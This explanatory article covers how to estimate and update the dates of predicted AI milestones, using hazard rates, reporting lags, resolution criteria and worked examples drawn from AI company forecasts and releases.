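# Estimating when predicted AI events will occur: timing uncertainty, schedule slippage and decisions that depend on dates

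## What a dated forecast says, and why its date is uncertain

Forecasts about artificial intelligence (AI) often pair a condition with a date, such as a company releasing a model by June or an AI system passing a certain test by 2027. Estimating when the condition will be met is a separate problem from judging whether it will be met at all. People who work on it borrow from statistics, project management and the record of earlier predictions. The condition is the *trigger*, and meeting it settles a forecast or starts a planned action. The *event time* is the unknown date on which the trigger is met.

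A checkable forecast needs a defined event, a date and a probability, and public forecasts often lack the probability. In March 2025 the AI company Anthropic told the US government that it expected "powerful AI", with abilities matching those of Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines, in late 2026 or early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, from late 2025, tried to make that forecast checkable (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a loose name for AI at roughly human level in all areas). Anthropic's descriptions left open how much work such a system would have to automate. The wording also ranged from "we expect", which sounds like more than 50%, to "could", which might mean 25%. Redwood assumed about 50%. It proposed to count the prediction as false if, by the start of July 2027, AI systems obviously could not do any of several things,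 of which AI research with virtually no human help was the easiest to judge. Redwood's own probability for powerful AI by early 2027 was around 6%, more than 40 percentage points below the one it assumed for Anthropic.

### Two uses of a trigger

A forecasting site settles a question with a trigger agreed on in advance. Metaculus, a platform that collects and scores forecasters' probabilities, likens a question's resolution criteria to a legal contract. Administrators later apply the criteria as written. In its guidance, Metaculus rejects "When will the United States collapse?" as too ambiguous. A question that worked was when the World Health Organization would next declare an international public health emergency. It resolved to 23 July 2022, the day of the declaration. If nobody can establish what happened, the administrators resolve the question as Ambiguous. If the facts are clear but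 a key assumption of the question has failed, they annul it. Neither outcome is scored.

An action can also be tied to a trigger instead of a date. *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Karnofsky, 2024) describes commitments of the form "if an AI model has capability X, protections Y must be in place", with release or development delayed if Y is not ready. His example of X is the ability to advise a malicious actor well enough to give that person a substantial chance of producing and releasing a chemical or biological weapon. Such a commitment contains no date, which Karnofsky counts as an advantage because people who think X is imminent and people who think it is decades away can both agree to it. But dates still matter for building Y. Karnofsky gives the example of a company that expects X in N years and therefore has to staff its security work in time.

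If the evidence reaches Metaculus three months after the event, the administrators can still resolve the question with the right date, but a protective measure that starts three months late may be worthless. Karnofsky's remedy is a *buffer*, which means setting the trigger to fire when tests suggest that the dangerous capability is near, before it is clearly present.

### Forecasts, targets, promises and scenarios

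Suppose a laboratory says in month 0 that it will release a new model in month 6. An outside review team will examine the model and must be ready when it comes out. What exactly did the laboratory say?

The laboratory's "month 6" could be an estimate, a target or a commitment, and an outsider who hears only the date cannot tell which. McConnell (2006), in *Software Estimation: Demystifying the Black Art*, complains that executives who ask for an "estimate" are often asking for something else. An estimate is a prediction of how long the work will take. A target is what the business would like, such as a version to demonstrate at a trade show in May. A commitment is a promise to deliver defined functions, at a defined quality, by a certain date, and it may be bolder or more cautious than the estimate. The laboratory's engineers might think they are about as likely as not to finish by month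 8, while its managers want month 6 and its sales staff have promised a customer month 9. The three dates can differ without anyone lying or being confused.

The review team also has to keep its forecast separate from its plan. OTexts' *Forecasting, planning and goals*, part of a forecasting textbook, defines a forecast as the most accurate prediction possible given all the information available, and planning as the response to forecasts and goals. Suppose the team decides to be ready by month 5 because missing the release would be far worse than a few idle weeks. A later chapter, OTexts' *Key principles*, discusses a similar choice by a firm that overstocks because lost sales cost more than spare inventory, and treats it as part of planning. The team's forecast should still reflect the evidence. If the team writes "month 5" into its forecast, it loses the estimate it needs for its next decision,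 such as how long to keep paying the reviewers if the release doesn't happen.

A date in a scenario can mean something different from the same date in a forecast. The UN's climate panel, IPCC (2023), describes its scenarios as neither predictions nor forecasts; each works out the consequences of a consistent set of assumptions. That description fits AI scenarios less well. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) aimed at predictive accuracy and used the year its writers thought most likely, though their median dates were later. Even so, a detailed story is a poor guide to how probable its details are. Eli Lifland, who co-wrote the scenario, explained part of the difficulty in an AXRP podcast interview, *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026). Vague statements are more likely to come true than specific ones, but a writer who picks the most likely development at every step ends up with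 a story that has too few extraordinary events. Lifland gave the example of an extraordinary event with a 3% chance each month. The best guess for any given month is that it will not happen, but if the months are independent, the chance of at least one such event over two years is 52%.

### Reading the dates off a distribution

The review team needs to know the chance that the model will be out by each date that matters to it, called a cumulative probability, and "month 6" alone doesn't provide this. Let T be the event time, in months after the announcement, and F(t) the chance that T is no later than t. The second column below gives an illustrative forecast for the release, and the remaining columns are calculated from it.

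| Month t | Chance of release by then, F(t) | Chance since the previous row | The same, per month | Hazard rate per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10% | 10% | 2% | 2% |
| 6 | 30% | 20% | 20% | 22% |
| 8 | 50% | 20% | 10% | 15% |
| 12 | 75% | 25% | 6% | 16% |
| 18 | 90% | 15% | 2.5% | 14% |
| Later or never | | 10% | | |

The laboratory has a 30% chance of meeting its announced date and a 25% chance of taking more than twice as long as announced. Contributors to the Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety research, call a forecaster calibrated if events to which the forecaster assigns a given probability happen that percentage of the time. If the team is calibrated, about thirty of every hundred announcements it rated like this one should come true on schedule.

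The *median date* is the date by which the event is as likely as not to have happened, here month 8. The most likely date, or mode, is earlier. It falls between months 5 and 6, where a single month holds 20% of the probability. (One has to compare periods of equal length to see this. The row for month 12 has the biggest share, 25%, only because it covers four months.)

The mean is the average of all possible event times, weighted by their probabilities, and it depends heavily on the last row. If each release falls in the middle of its interval, the mean for releases up to month 18 is about month 8.3. The mean for the whole forecast is then 10.5 if the remaining 10% of cases arrive around month 30, and 13.5 if they arrive around month 60, even though the forecast for the first 18 months is the same. If there is any chance that the release never happens, the forecast has no finite mean.

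The three measures differ because the laboratory can beat its date by six months at most but can miss it by years. A long tail of late dates makes the mean much later and the median somewhat later, but does not move the mode. Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, an essay by the philosopher Toby Ord, discusses an early 2026 forecast by Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of the 2027 scenario, for AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The distribution peaked in 2028, yet Kokotajlo gave only a 27% chance of arrival by then. The median was 2030, and the middle 80% of the probability ran from 2027 to some time after 2050. Ord worries that a listener who hears "four years" will think of roughly three to five.

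Confusing the measures can also make a forecast appear to change when it hasn't. *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, from the AI Futures Project, which Kokotajlo leads, objected in January 2026 to press reports that compared the group's old most likely year (the mode) with newer median-based figures. Kokotajlo's median for AGI had slipped from 2028 to December 2030, but measuring from the old mode, 2027, added about a year to the slip.

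The table needs its last row because some announced things never happen. A laboratory may cancel a model, fold it into the next one or keep it for its own use. Inc. Russia, reporting on a letter that the UK's AI Security Institute published on 30 November 2026, notes that some of the strongest models may never reach the market. Metaculus's guidance for question writers recommends leaving the end of a date range open if there is even a small chance that the answer lies outside it. With a modest chance of "never", the median date is still defined but the mean is not, which is a good reason to prefer the median. Once that chance passes 50%, there is no median date either, and the best answer is that the event will probably never happen.

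An open end also limits what people can learn from past cases. One Metaculus question asked when SpaceX's Super Heavy booster would fly. The booster had not flown by 29 March 2022, the last date in the range, so the question resolved as "later than" that date. Statisticians call such a case *right-censored*, meaning that it was unfinished when they collected the data and they know only a minimum for how long it took. If the laboratory has released nothing by month 10, its delay is right-censored at ten months.

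The last column of the table holds the *hazard rate*, the chance per unit of time that the event happens now, given that it has not happened yet. Death rates are the familiar example. Steinhardt (2021), in *Base Rates and Reference Classes*, looked up the yearly death rate for a man of 78, found about 5.1%, and got a risk of roughly 15% over three years. For a single month the formula is

hazard = (F(t+1) − F(t)) / (1 − F(t)).

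Between months 5 and 6, this gives 20% divided by the 90% of cases still open, or 22%. For longer intervals, the table shows the constant monthly rate that would produce the same total. Between months 6 and 8, for example, the share of cases still open falls from 70% to 50%, which is equivalent to about 15% of the remaining cases closing each month.

After month 6, the chance per month as seen from month 0 drops from 10% to 2.5%, but the hazard rate in the column beside it barely changes. A team still waiting at month 12 has about the same chance of a release in the next month as a team waiting at month 8. If some of the probability belongs to "never", however, the hazard rate must eventually fall towards zero.

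### Where the error in a date comes from

A forecast date can turn out wrong for several unrelated reasons.

- The condition may be vague: Ord compares AGI to a cloud on a mountainside, which hikers enter without being able to say at which step they were inside it.
- The rate of progress may be uncertain: METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimated that Anthropic was advancing at about twice its historical rate but would not be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times, according to Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, and over that range a year's worth of progress at the old pace takes anywhere from nine months down to four.
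- Schedules run late, even those of forecasters: Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, published their second-quarter forecast in mid-August because other publications and changes to their model had held it up.
- Something the event depends on may be missing, and the AI Security Institute's letter, as Inc. Russia summarises it, names shortages of computing power and of new training data as possible brakes on progress.
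- Someone may delay the event on purpose, which is why Lifland and colleagues offer a *conditional forecast*, one that holds only under a stated assumption: AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will likely arrive in 2027 if there is no substantial deliberate slowdown.
- News of the event may arrive late, since companies increasingly use their strongest models internally for months before the public sees them, a practice the same letter describes.

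Most of these reasons suggest delay, and the illustrative forecast is also skewed toward later dates. But it includes a 10% chance of a release by month 5, when the review team may still be hiring.

AI forecasts have been both too early and too late. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, expected AI to start writing 90% of code sometime between June and September 2025. Late that year, Redwood Research judged that this had not come true, though it said the case was somewhat complicated. In November 2026, Lifland and colleagues calculated from METR's figures that AI was speeding up progress at Anthropic by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, the most aggressive of their model forecasts had put the chance of a speedup that large by that date at under 4%.

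The factor of 1.7 is inferred from rough estimates, and not everyone accepts the account of AI progress it belongs to. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam cites internal OpenAI data on the length of real tasks that AI completes 80% of the time. In these data, that length grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations from benchmarks had implied.

Kokotajlo has moved his own dates both earlier and later. According to the record the AI Futures Project published, his median for AGI was roughly 2070 in 2018 (a reconstruction from a single probability), 2027 by the end of 2022, and December 2030 in January 2026. Three months later, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved his median for fully automated coding earlier, from late 2029 to mid-2028. A well-informed forecaster therefore changed direction twice in under four years, though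 this does not show that any of the dates was wrong.

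## Deciding which date counts: achievement, announcement, release or confirmation

Before estimating when an event will happen, a forecaster has to choose the event. Suppose the model that the laboratory promised for month 6 matters to people because it can break into computer networks without human help. That capability has at least seven dates. The months below are invented.

| Month | What happens | Who needs this date |
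|---|---|---|
| 3 | The model first breaks into a test network inside the laboratory | The laboratory's security staff |
| 4 | The laboratory discloses the result | Investors and journalists |
| 6 | Selected companies get access | Firms that want to repair their software first |
| 7 | Anyone in the United States can use the model | Firms that expect attacks |
| 9 | The model becomes available in the European Union | European customers and regulators |
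| 10 | Outside testers publish their own measurement | Anyone who distrusts the laboratory's figures |
| 11 | A forecasting site accepts the condition as met | Forecasters waiting for a score |

The forecast "AI will be able to break into networks by month 8" is met five months early if the date in the first row counts, and three months late if the date in the last row counts.

Outsiders can sometimes date two of these steps for a real model. OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, posted on 6 September 2026, describes preliminary evidence on 7 August that its model GPT-6 Astra might have "critical" hacking abilities, a level in the company's own risk framework. OpenAI then restricted the model to more secure research environments. Anyone who dated the evidence by the post would place it 30 days too late.

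The steps need not follow the order of the table, and some can be undone. The newsletter AI Central reports that a US government agency has completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased systems. Anthropic first shared its Claude Mythos model with selected organisations because of the cybersecurity risks, then publicly released Fable 5, a version with more safeguards. Three days later the US government ordered both models offline worldwide, according to *Why we have six months to regulate the AI* (2026), a commentary from the Brussels think tank CEPS. The answer to whether the public "has access" could therefore have changed within the same week.

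A model with publicly downloadable weights (the numbers that make up the trained network) has more dates to choose from. The Chinese company Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and immediately let people use it on hosted servers, but published the weights eleven days later. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), which uses this example, recommends recording four milestones per model: announcement, hosted availability, weight availability, and deployment by a particular kind of user. Deployment can come well after weight availability, since not everyone who can download Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion parameters has the hardware to run them.

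The right date depends on the question. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) dates each release by the announcement on the laboratory's web page, where there is one. That suits a study of markets, because investors react to news, but it would mislead someone asking when a European hospital could first use a model.

Ordinary words such as "deployment" can leave it unclear which date counts. In early April 2025, Google told reporters that a model card, a document with safety information, was "forthcoming" for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which it had already released. A week later, Fortune (2025) noted that the card had not appeared. British lawmakers later accused Google DeepMind of a breach of trust over the late safety report. Their letter, Fortune (2025) reported that August, asked the company to define "deployment" as the point when a model becomes publicly accessible.

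### The reporting lag

Let T be the month in which the capability first exists, and let L be the *reporting lag*, the time until the public learns of it or a judge confirms it. The date that people observe is

D = T + L.

Suppose the capability appears in month 4, 6 or 8, with probabilities of 25%, 50% and 25%. Whichever month it appears in, the lag is one, two or five months, with probabilities of 50%, 25% and 25%.

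| By the end of month | Chance that the capability exists | Chance that the public knows |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 25% | 0% |
| 6 | 75% | 19% |
| 8 | 100% | 56% |
| 10 | 100% | 81% |
| 13 | 100% | 100% |

The average lag is 2.25 months, so the mean moves from month 6 to month 8.25. The distribution also gets wider. Its standard deviation rises from 1.4 to 2.2 months, and the possible dates run from month 5 to month 13 instead of month 4 to month 8. A constant lag of 2.25 months would have moved the distribution without widening it.

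The general rule uses the variance, which is the square of the standard deviation:

Var(D) = Var(T) + Var(L) + 2 Cov(T, L).

The last term, the covariance, is zero in the example because the lag doesn't depend on when the capability appears. It would be positive if laboratories kept later and more dangerous capabilities secret for longer, and negative if competition made latecomers announce faster.

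With a lag like this, public silence is weak evidence that the capability does not exist yet. If the public has heard nothing by the end of month 6, the chance that the capability already exists has fallen only from 75% to 69%. A forecaster can also count the lag twice by mistake. A forecaster who works from the dates of past press releases is already forecasting D, and has to subtract a lag to get T.

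### Release in one country and not in another

Data exist for one of these lags, the wait between a model's release in the United States and in Europe. *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, a June 2026 study from the Centre for the Governance of AI, covers 375 releases of large language models by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. The researchers compared availability in the EU and the UK with that in the US, and used public sources to judge the most likely reason for each difference.

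The companies delayed or withheld 11% of the releases in the EU and 7% in the UK. Meta had the highest rates, about 26% and 15%. These figures combine late models with models that never arrived, and GovAI's summary of the results doesn't include an average delay. The only delay length it gives is 71 days, for the web version of Claude 3 Opus in the EU, when that model ranked highest on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that combines many benchmarks. European developers got access through the programming interface on the same day as Americans, so the length of the delay depends on which product is counted. The UK never had to wait for the top-ranked model.

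A forecaster can read this as no lag in about nine cases out of ten, with the release coming late or never in the rest. For a model released today, 11% is probably too high, because delays became rarer over the period and GovAI found none for publicly released models in the first five months of 2026. In those months, however, companies released several models only to selected organisations, and US export controls led Anthropic to withdraw Mythos and Fable. GovAI suggests that American security policy may now be a bigger obstacle for Europeans than European regulation.

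The study contains 68 cases of delay or non-release. That equals the EU and UK totals combined, so a model held back in both places seems to count twice. GovAI tentatively names regulation as the primary cause in 56 cases, though not necessarily the only one. In nine others, the main cause was something else, such as a shortage of computing power, missing language support or an unfinished product. Most of the regulatory cases concern data protection law, especially its application to training on personal data. Models that handle images, audio or video had more trouble than text models.

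The causes of the delays are less certain than their number. Public sources often contain only what the company chose to say, and a company that dislikes a rule has a reason to blame it. When Meta kept a Llama model that handles images and audio out of Europe, it cited the "unpredictable nature of the European regulatory environment", according to the policy institute CEPA. That may well be true, but it is also an argument in a political dispute. GovAI found no strong evidence that the EU's AI Act caused delays, but the Act's rules for general-purpose models had applied for only ten months of the study period and were not yet enforceable.

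### OpenAI's research intern

Achievement is harder to date than release because someone has to decide what counts. In late October 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, published two internal goals (post reproduced in Kellogg, 2025, *Bluesky Thread*). One was "an automated AI research intern by September of 2026", running on hundreds of thousands of graphics chips, and the other was a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028. Altman added that the company might "totally fail". Redwood Research noted soon afterwards that it was unclear how far these dates were predictions rather than ambitious targets.

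Altman's post did not define an intern, give a success rate or name anyone to judge whether the goal had been met. OpenAI published a definition on 6 September 2026, in the same post in which it declared the goal met "according to our measurements". It defined a research intern as a system that can do clearly specified research under human direction, including work that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The definition does not mention the graphics chips.

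The published measurements cover shorter tasks. OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether its coding agents had done what researchers asked, and excluded cases with an uncertain outcome. Success rates generally rose between January and July. But over the previous six months, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had needed at least one human intervention.

OpenAI published newer figures on 18 November in a second post under the same main title, *Research acceleration* (2026). Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan* (2026) reports that agents working on their own completed an estimated 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks in October, up from 23% in March, and 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks, up from 13%. They completed 79% of jobs that involved monitoring a training run, 35% of those that involved launching one, and 25% of those that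 involved writing code for the systems that run finished models. OpenAI warned that part of the improvement may have occurred because researchers changed which tasks they hand over.

Whether and when OpenAI reached its goal depends on the reading:

- If an intern is a system that a researcher would choose over a human intern for most tasks, the date may be earlier than September. Noam Brown, a senior OpenAI researcher, told The Information before the deadline that GPT-5.6 already met that description.
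- If it is a system that can do well-defined tasks under direction, OpenAI's declaration of 6 September is reasonable. Human interns need direction too. But "can" has no success rate attached, and OpenAI wrote the definition, took the measurements and gave the verdict.
- If it has to complete, unaided, at least half of the tasks that take a person four to eight hours, OpenAI had not reached the goal in October.

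The deadline is also ambiguous, because "by September" can mean before the month begins or before it ends. On the first reading, the announcement was six days late, although the capability itself may have been on time, since most of the data came from before September. On 29 September, *‘We now have an AI research intern’* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Altman had said those words at a developer conference. His statement gives a third possible date for someone who counts only public statements by the chief executive.

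### Anthropic's powerful AI

The date Anthropic predicted for powerful AI, late 2026 or early 2027, has not yet arrived, so there is still time to settle what would count as meeting the prediction. Redwood traced Anthropic's shifting wording to its sources. The blog post that said "we expect" cited an essay by Dario Amodei, but the essay said only that powerful AI could come as early as 2026 and might take much longer. The formal submission to the government used "could" for the date but also stated that the technology "will be built during this Administration", which Redwood took to imply a probability of perhaps 80% before January 2029.

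Redwood then turned Amodei's description, a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", into three capabilities. Such AI should be able to advance AI research with virtually no human help, at least about as fast as human researchers would; do nearly all the remote scientific work of any one company in most fields; and automate the vast majority of white-collar jobs that people can do remotely. Redwood would itself read "early 2027" as the first third of the year, but it allowed the whole first half and so set its cutoff at the start of July.

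The reporting lag matters here because Anthropic did not predict a public release, and a company could build such a system and keep it for internal use. Redwood thought that scientific and white-collar work could also take longer to judge than AI research, partly because an AI needs time to learn how a particular workplace operates. Redwood still expected strong public evidence to follow soon.

To avoid waiting until mid-2027, Redwood also worked backwards to a schedule that Anthropic might accept. On that schedule, AI would make research engineers almost three times as fast by June 2026. By September it would usually complete engineering tasks that take a person many months, and by December it would do nearly all research engineering. Redwood's own forecast for December 2026 was much slower, with engineers about 1.75 times as fast and AI usually completing tasks that take a person nearly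 a day.

In November 2025, Redwood put the probability of powerful AI by early 2027 at 6% and said it would raise that to perhaps 15% if the June milestones were met. Anyone quoting the 6% should include the date of the estimate.

Later evidence is mixed. OpenAI's October success rates are far below the September milestone, though they come from a different company and from tasks that researchers chose to delegate. But in November 2026, after an eleven-week review inside Anthropic, METR estimated that the company was improving its models 1.9 times as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. It attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI, according to Infobae. That is a bigger effect than Redwood's reasoning would suggest for this stage, since Redwood had thought that even engineers working ten times as fast might speed up AI progress by only around 70%. Still, none of the tasks measured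 in August was fully automated, and Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development that month, with humans supervising.

### When a noisy test fires the trigger

METR estimated that progress was 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. A government that had decided to act once the pace doubled would do nothing if it relied on the estimate alone, even though the pace could easily have more than doubled.

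Repeated testing creates a different problem. Suppose testers draw a new random sample of 100 tasks each month, a trigger fires when a model passes at least 50 of them, and the model's true success rate rises by five percentage points a month. The last two columns compare a rule that fires on the first passing result with a rule that requires two consecutive passing results.

| Test | True success rate | Chance of a passing result | Fired by now, first pass | Fired by now, two in a row |
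|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 3% | 3% | 0% |
| 2 | 45% | 18% | 20% | 0.5% |
| 3 | 50% | 54% | 63% | 10% |
| 4 | 55% | 87% | 95% | 48% |

The first rule has a 20% chance of firing before the true rate reaches 50%, because every extra test is another opportunity for a lucky result. Requiring two passes almost removes that risk. But the stricter rule still hasn't fired in about half of cases by the fourth test, when the model is already above the threshold. A forecasting site might prefer the stricter rule because its main goal is accuracy. For a safety measure, a false alarm at 45% may do much less harm than a month's delay at 55%.

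Larger samples reduce this noise, but they don't help when every test errs in the same direction. The trigger fires late if testers fail to get the best out of a model. It fires early if the model has seen the answers in training, or if people give it only the tasks it is good at. OpenAI acknowledged this last problem in its own figures.

### Writing the condition

OpenAI could have defined its goal as having the strongest model available to its researchers complete at least half of 200 research tasks, without human intervention, by 23:59 UTC on 30 September 2026. The tasks would be drawn at random from those that take a skilled researcher two to four days. METR would judge the results from complete logs and publish its verdict by 31 December.

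This version is less inspiring than "research intern", and someone may object that it measures the wrong thing, but people can raise that objection before the date instead of after it. The wording settles six matters.

- The object is a model that OpenAI's own staff can use, so the condition concerns internal achievement. "Available to paying customers in the EU" would be a different forecast with a later date.
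- The threshold has a number, a task length and a rule about human help. With 200 tasks and a true success rate of 50%, the measured rate will usually fall within seven percentage points of the true one. The writer has to say whether 49% counts as a failure or leads to a second test.
- The judge needs access and should have no stake in the answer. Employees have the access, but their company benefits from a yes. An outside evaluator working inside the company, as METR did at Anthropic, comes closer to having both.
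- The evidence consists of complete logs, and the condition should also state what happens to unclear cases. OpenAI's classifier left them out. Counting them as failures would have produced lower success rates from the same work.
- The cutoff names an hour and a time zone, because 23:59 UTC on 30 September is still the afternoon in San Francisco and already 1 October in Tokyo. Evidence has its own, later deadline, so that a reporting lag of up to three months doesn't turn a success into a failure.
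- The measure may disappear, or its publisher may replace it with a new version on a different scale. Redwood warned in 2025 that METR's set of tasks might no longer be meaningful by the end of 2026, for lack of enough hard ones. The condition should therefore name a substitute, or say who will choose one.

A forecasting site can annul a question if no substitute exists for the measure it relies on. A company whose safety plan depends on that measure cannot do the same, because the dangerous capability may arrive anyway. The plan needs a default, such as treating the trigger as met until someone supplies a new test.

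## Building a distribution over dates and updating it while nothing happens

Once the review team has decided which release date counts, it needs a probability for each possible date and a rule for updating those probabilities in months when it hears nothing. The team can derive both from the hazard rate.

### From a hazard rate to a forecast

Let S(t) = 1 − F(t) be the chance that the event has not happened by time t. Statisticians call S the survival function, because much of the early work on waiting times concerned deaths. Chen (2024), in *An Introduction to Deep Survival Analysis Models for Predicting Time-to-Event Outcomes*, shows how to get S from the hazard rate h(t). In a very short interval dt, the event happens in a share h(t)dt of the cases still open, so S changes at the rate

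dS/dt = −h(t) S(t).

Dividing both sides by S(t) turns the left side into the slope of ln S(t). Adding up that slope from time 0, when S equals 1, gives

S(t) = exp(−∫₀ᵗ h(u) du).

For a forecast in whole months, the team can multiply the monthly chances that the event doesn't occur instead of using calculus. In its illustrative forecast, 10% of the probability came before month 5, the hazard was 22% in the next month, and it was about 15% in each of the two months after that. The chance of still waiting at month 8 is therefore 0.90 × 0.78 × 0.85 × 0.85, or about 50%. Adding hazards doesn't work, because 15% a month for a year would come to 180%, while the correct chance of the event occurring within the year is 1 − 0.85¹², or 86%.

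The simplest assumption is a constant hazard c, for which S(t) = exp(−ct). Let p be the chance that the event happens within some window. If nothing has happened and a fraction r of the window is left, the chance that the rest also passes quietly is (1 − p)^r, so the updated forecast is

1 − (1 − p)^r.

A forecaster who starts with 60% for the next 12 months should therefore be at 1 − 0.4^0.5, about 37%, after six quiet months.

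Suppose the forecaster had instead spread the 60% evenly over the year, at 5 percentage points per month. Six months without the event rule out 30 points of the original probability and leave 70, of which 30 belong to the second half of the year. The new forecast is 30/70, or 43%. This is higher than it would be under a constant hazard, because an even spread implies a rising one. The chance that the event happens in a given month, if it hasn't happened already, rises from 5% in the first month to 11% in the last.

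A forecaster can easily forget the division and just halve the forecast to 30%. *Decay Functions*, a post about building an AI forecasting bot, does this when it treats a constant hazard as a forecast that declines in a straight line. The shortcut makes little difference for unlikely events. If the forecast had started at 10%, all three methods would give between 5.0% and 5.3% after six months.

### Hazards that rise or fall

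The Weibull distribution adds one number, the shape k, to the constant-hazard model:

S(t) = exp(−(t/λ)^k), with hazard h(t) = (k/λ)(t/λ)^(k−1).

The scale λ sets the overall length of the wait. The hazard is constant if k is 1, rises if k is above 1 and falls if k is below 1. After a quiet period s in a window of length W, the updated forecast is 1 − (1 − p)^(1 − (s/W)^k), which reduces to the earlier formula when k is 1. Every forecast in the table starts at 60% for 12 months.

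| Quiet months so far | Falling hazard (k = 0.5) | Constant hazard (k = 1) | Evenly spread probability | Rising hazard (k = 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| 3 | 37% | 50% | 53% | 59% |
| 6 | 24% | 37% | 43% | 55% |
| 9 | 12% | 20% | 27% | 41% |
| 11 | 4% | 7% | 11% | 19% |

Two people who agree on 60% in January can disagree by more than 30 percentage points in July, even with the same information. A forecast of "60% this year" doesn't specify how the probability is spread over the year. The forecaster should record the shape parameter k at the start, before they are tempted to choose a value that makes the forecast look right.

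A rising hazard fits an event that needs a lot of work first. A laboratory that has only begun to train a model is unlikely to release it next week, and three months without a release at that stage should barely change the forecast. Negotiations with a deadline are similar. *Decay Functions* uses the example of a US debt ceiling deal that has a 70% chance of happening by the end of the year, with only a tenth of that probability (7 percentage points) in the first eleven months. After eleven months without a deal, the forecast should still be 63/93, or 68%.

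A falling hazard fits reactions to something that has just happened. In the post's example, a ceasefire has a 40% chance of collapsing within a year, but if it survives the first half of the year, its chance of collapsing in the second half might be 10%. A Weibull curve with k of about one third fits those figures. Government reactions to an AI release may follow the same pattern. The order that took Anthropic's Mythos and Fable offline came three days after Fable's public release, and a model that has been on sale for a year is probably less likely to face such an order than one released a few days ago.

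A constant hazard suits events that could come in any week, such as the theft of a model's weights by an outsider, and is a reasonable default when the forecaster has no good argument for another shape. But AI companies often announce things at their own conferences, which can create a spike in the middle of the window, and no choice of k produces one. If a conference in month 7 carries 20% of the probability, it is better to enter that 20% by hand and remove it if the conference passes without the announcement.

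The forecaster also has to decide when the clock starts. Chen stresses this for medical data, where a patient's time might run from admission to intensive care. For a model release, the clock could start at the announcement or when training begins. With a constant hazard the choice makes no difference, but with k = 3 a model ten months into training has a far higher hazard than one announced yesterday.

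Data on past cases can help to estimate k, but they are less informative about the tails of the distribution. In February 2026 Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, discussed Weibull curves that Gus Hamilton had fitted to AI agents' failures within a task. The same mathematics applies to calendar dates. The shape parameter was about 0.6 for most AI agents and 0.37 for humans, so the risk of failure per minute declined as the task went on for both. A log-logistic curve fitted the data slightly better, but the two curves gave estimates that differed by a factor of 20 for the length of task AI could complete 99% of the time. A curve chosen because it fits the middle of the data is likely to be similarly unreliable for the earliest and latest 1% of dates.

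### Why a forecast can fall predictably

Probability theory has a rule that forecasters should not expect their forecasts to move in a particular direction. Anyone who is sure their forecast will be 37% in July should already forecast 37%. The forecaster with the constant hazard seems to break this rule by starting with a forecast of 60% and planning to lower it.

The rule concerns the average over everything that might happen, however, and the plan covers only the case in which nothing does. By July there is a 37% chance that the event has happened, and the forecast is then 100%. In the other 63% of cases it is 37%. The average is

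0.37 × 100% + 0.63 × 37% = 60%.

The forecast drifts down slowly in most cases and jumps up in the rest. A month in which nothing happens is evidence, so a forecaster who stays at 60% through six such months is ignoring it, unless good news has cancelled it out.

A *conditional prediction curve* shows, for each future date, the forecast a person would give on that date knowing only what they know today and that the event still hasn't happened. Someone who records a whole curve doesn't have to return every week to lower the number by hand. A platform averaging forecasts made at different times can first use each curve to update its forecast to today's date. If the hazard is constant, the formula above produces the whole curve from a single number.

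The shape of the curve depends on the type of question.

- "Will the laboratory release the model by December?" has a curve that falls, or at least never rises. If the question asks whether the laboratory will *fail* to release it by December, the curve goes up instead.
- "Will the parliament pass the AI bill in the vote on 3 December?" has a flat curve. Nothing can settle the question before the vote, so the passage of time alone carries no information.
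- "Will the laboratory release its model before its rival does?" is a race, and its curve can go up, down or both.

The review team's forecast belongs to the first type. At month 0, the team gave the release a 50% chance of happening by month 8, 75% by month 12 and 90% by month 18. The next table shows what this forecast implies if there is no release and no news. It assumes that the probability is spread evenly within each interval.

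| No release by month | New median date | Median remaining wait | Chance of release by month 18 | Chance of later or never |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | month 8 | 8 months | 90% | 10% |
| 6 | month 10.4 | 4.4 months | 86% | 14% |
| 8 | month 12 | 4 months | 80% | 20% |
| 12 | month 17 | 5 months | 60% | 40% |

At month 8, half of the original probability is gone. The new median is the date that splits the remaining half equally, which is month 12, when the original F reaches 75%. At month 12, only 25% remains, and the new median is month 17, when F reaches 87.5%. After four more months of waiting, the team's median remaining wait has grown from four months to five.

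The team's date has moved from month 8 to month 12 to month 17, always a few months ahead. The team never changed its mind, since anyone could have worked out all three dates at month 0. The wait grows because the cases that would have ended early have been ruled out, which has raised the share of "later or never" cases from a tenth to two fifths. The moving date will still look like incompetence to the people who pay the reviewers.

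A published forecast for AGI or something close to it works the same way. Kokotajlo's forecast, which Toby Ord discusses in *Broad Timelines*, gave a 27% chance by 2028 and a median of 2030. If the event hasn't happened by 2028, the chance that it happens by 2030 falls from 50% to (50 − 27)/73, or 32%, even if Kokotajlo has learned nothing else discouraging.

### Races between events

Statisticians call problems about which of several events will happen first "competing risks" problems. In Chen's example, patients with liver disease may either die or receive a transplant first. If two events have constant hazards a and b, the event with hazard a happens first with probability a/(a + b), and that probability stays the same as long as neither has happened.

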